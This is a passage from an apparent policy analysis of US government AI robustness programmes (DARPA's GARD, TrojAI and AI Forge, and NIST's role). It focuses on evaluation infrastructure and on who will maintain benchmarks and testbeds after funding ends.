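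Difficulty also can't fully explain what happened with GARD, because its teams shared common tests in Armory's scenarios. RobustBench, the academic leaderboard, shows that outsiders can compare defences against evasion too, at least under one narrow threat model. DARPA could have asked NIST to host a public contest on a few of GARD's scenarios and let anyone submit a stronger attack.

Both factors probably mattered. The simpler task made a leaderboard possible, and because NIST was involved early, a public institution ran it. Two programmes are too few to separate the causes with confidence. A better test would be a programme on evasion attacks in which NIST ran the evaluation from the beginning.

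TrojAI wasn't a complete success as shared infrastructure either. Its data did spread. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) tested a new detector on TrojAI's models and describes a permissive licence and downloadable training, test and hold-out sets for each round. But Reese and colleagues had hoped for more involvement from outside researchers, and they thought the programme was ending too soon. They call for standard methods of testing AI security and list many topics for further research, but they don't assign the leaderboard or the datasets to anyone. NIST ran the tests during the programme, but its early role didn't settle who would pay afterwards.

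### The AI Action Plan's joint programme

The White House has since asked for a programme that involves both DARPA and NIST from the start. Its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) called on DARPA to lead the work with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIST's CAISI. The programme was to cover interpretability (making a model's behaviour understandable to people), control and adversarial robustness.

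The result is AI Forge, whose organisers met eight leading AI companies and chief AI officers from more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies in January 2026 to agree on research problems. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), published that June, lists 15 of these problems, including five on robustness.

One of the five overlaps with the work of GARD and Dioptra. DARPA asked for taxonomies of attacks, uniform metrics for performance under adaptive attack, benchmarks with realistic threat models, and testbeds that turn red teams' findings into repeatable tests. The description doesn't mention Armory, Dioptra or NIST's taxonomy. Seven years after announcing GARD, DARPA was again asking researchers for much of what it had wanted then, this time for agents and language models.

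The money will go to universities. In *AI Forge Program* (2026), a request for information dated 1 June, DARPA expected to fund several projects a year, each for up to one year and with $750,000 to $3 million or more. It asked universities for evidence that they had passed technology to users before. DARPA received nearly 130 responses, according to its *AI Forge* web page.

*About AI Forge*, on the website that the company GovSignals runs for the programme, explains the process. Riverside Research collects the universities' proposals, and a governing council chooses among them. The winners get 12 months and then demonstrate their results to the council. The first cycle capped each budget at $1.5 million. Researchers should release their work under a permissive open-source licence, preferably Apache 2.0.

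The government sponsors include CAISI, the CDAO and IARPA, so the likely users of a robustness test are involved before the research begins, a clear improvement on GARD's plan. But CAISI's published role is to help guide the research, and the plans don't include it building test data or running a leaderboard, as NIST did for TrojAI. NIST now calls the unit CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guidelines, voluntary standards and evaluations among the unit's duties and specifically mentions backdoors in foreign systems, but it doesn't include maintaining other people's tools.

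The rules also exclude federally funded research and development centres. MITRE runs one for NIST and had staff on both GARD and Dioptra, so the organisation with the most experience of the two efforts can't contribute through that centre.

The programme is still at an early stage. GovSignals' *AI Forge* describes the first cycle as closed, but the programme's website showed no active projects or published outcomes, and no announcement of an award was found. The website may be out of date. The organisers plan to publish the next schedule on 23 October 2026.

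The research problems have already changed for the second cycle. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists nine problems and adds AI assurance as a fourth subject. Robustness now has two problems, one on resisting adversaries who adapt and one on recovering from an attack. Benchmarking for robustness no longer has its own heading, though some of it may continue under assurance, where one problem is how to justify trust in a system as conditions change.

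None of the published plans assigns anyone to maintain the tools. DARPA says it will judge AI Forge partly by whether it leaves behind shared tools, common standards and credible benchmarks. A university team can write a benchmark in 12 months and publish it under an open licence, but then its funding will end and the students who wrote the code will eventually graduate. CAISI could take over the best results, or the council could pay a team to maintain them. Unless one of them does, AI Forge's benchmarks could end up like Armory's scenarios, free to download but with nobody responsible for keeping them usable.
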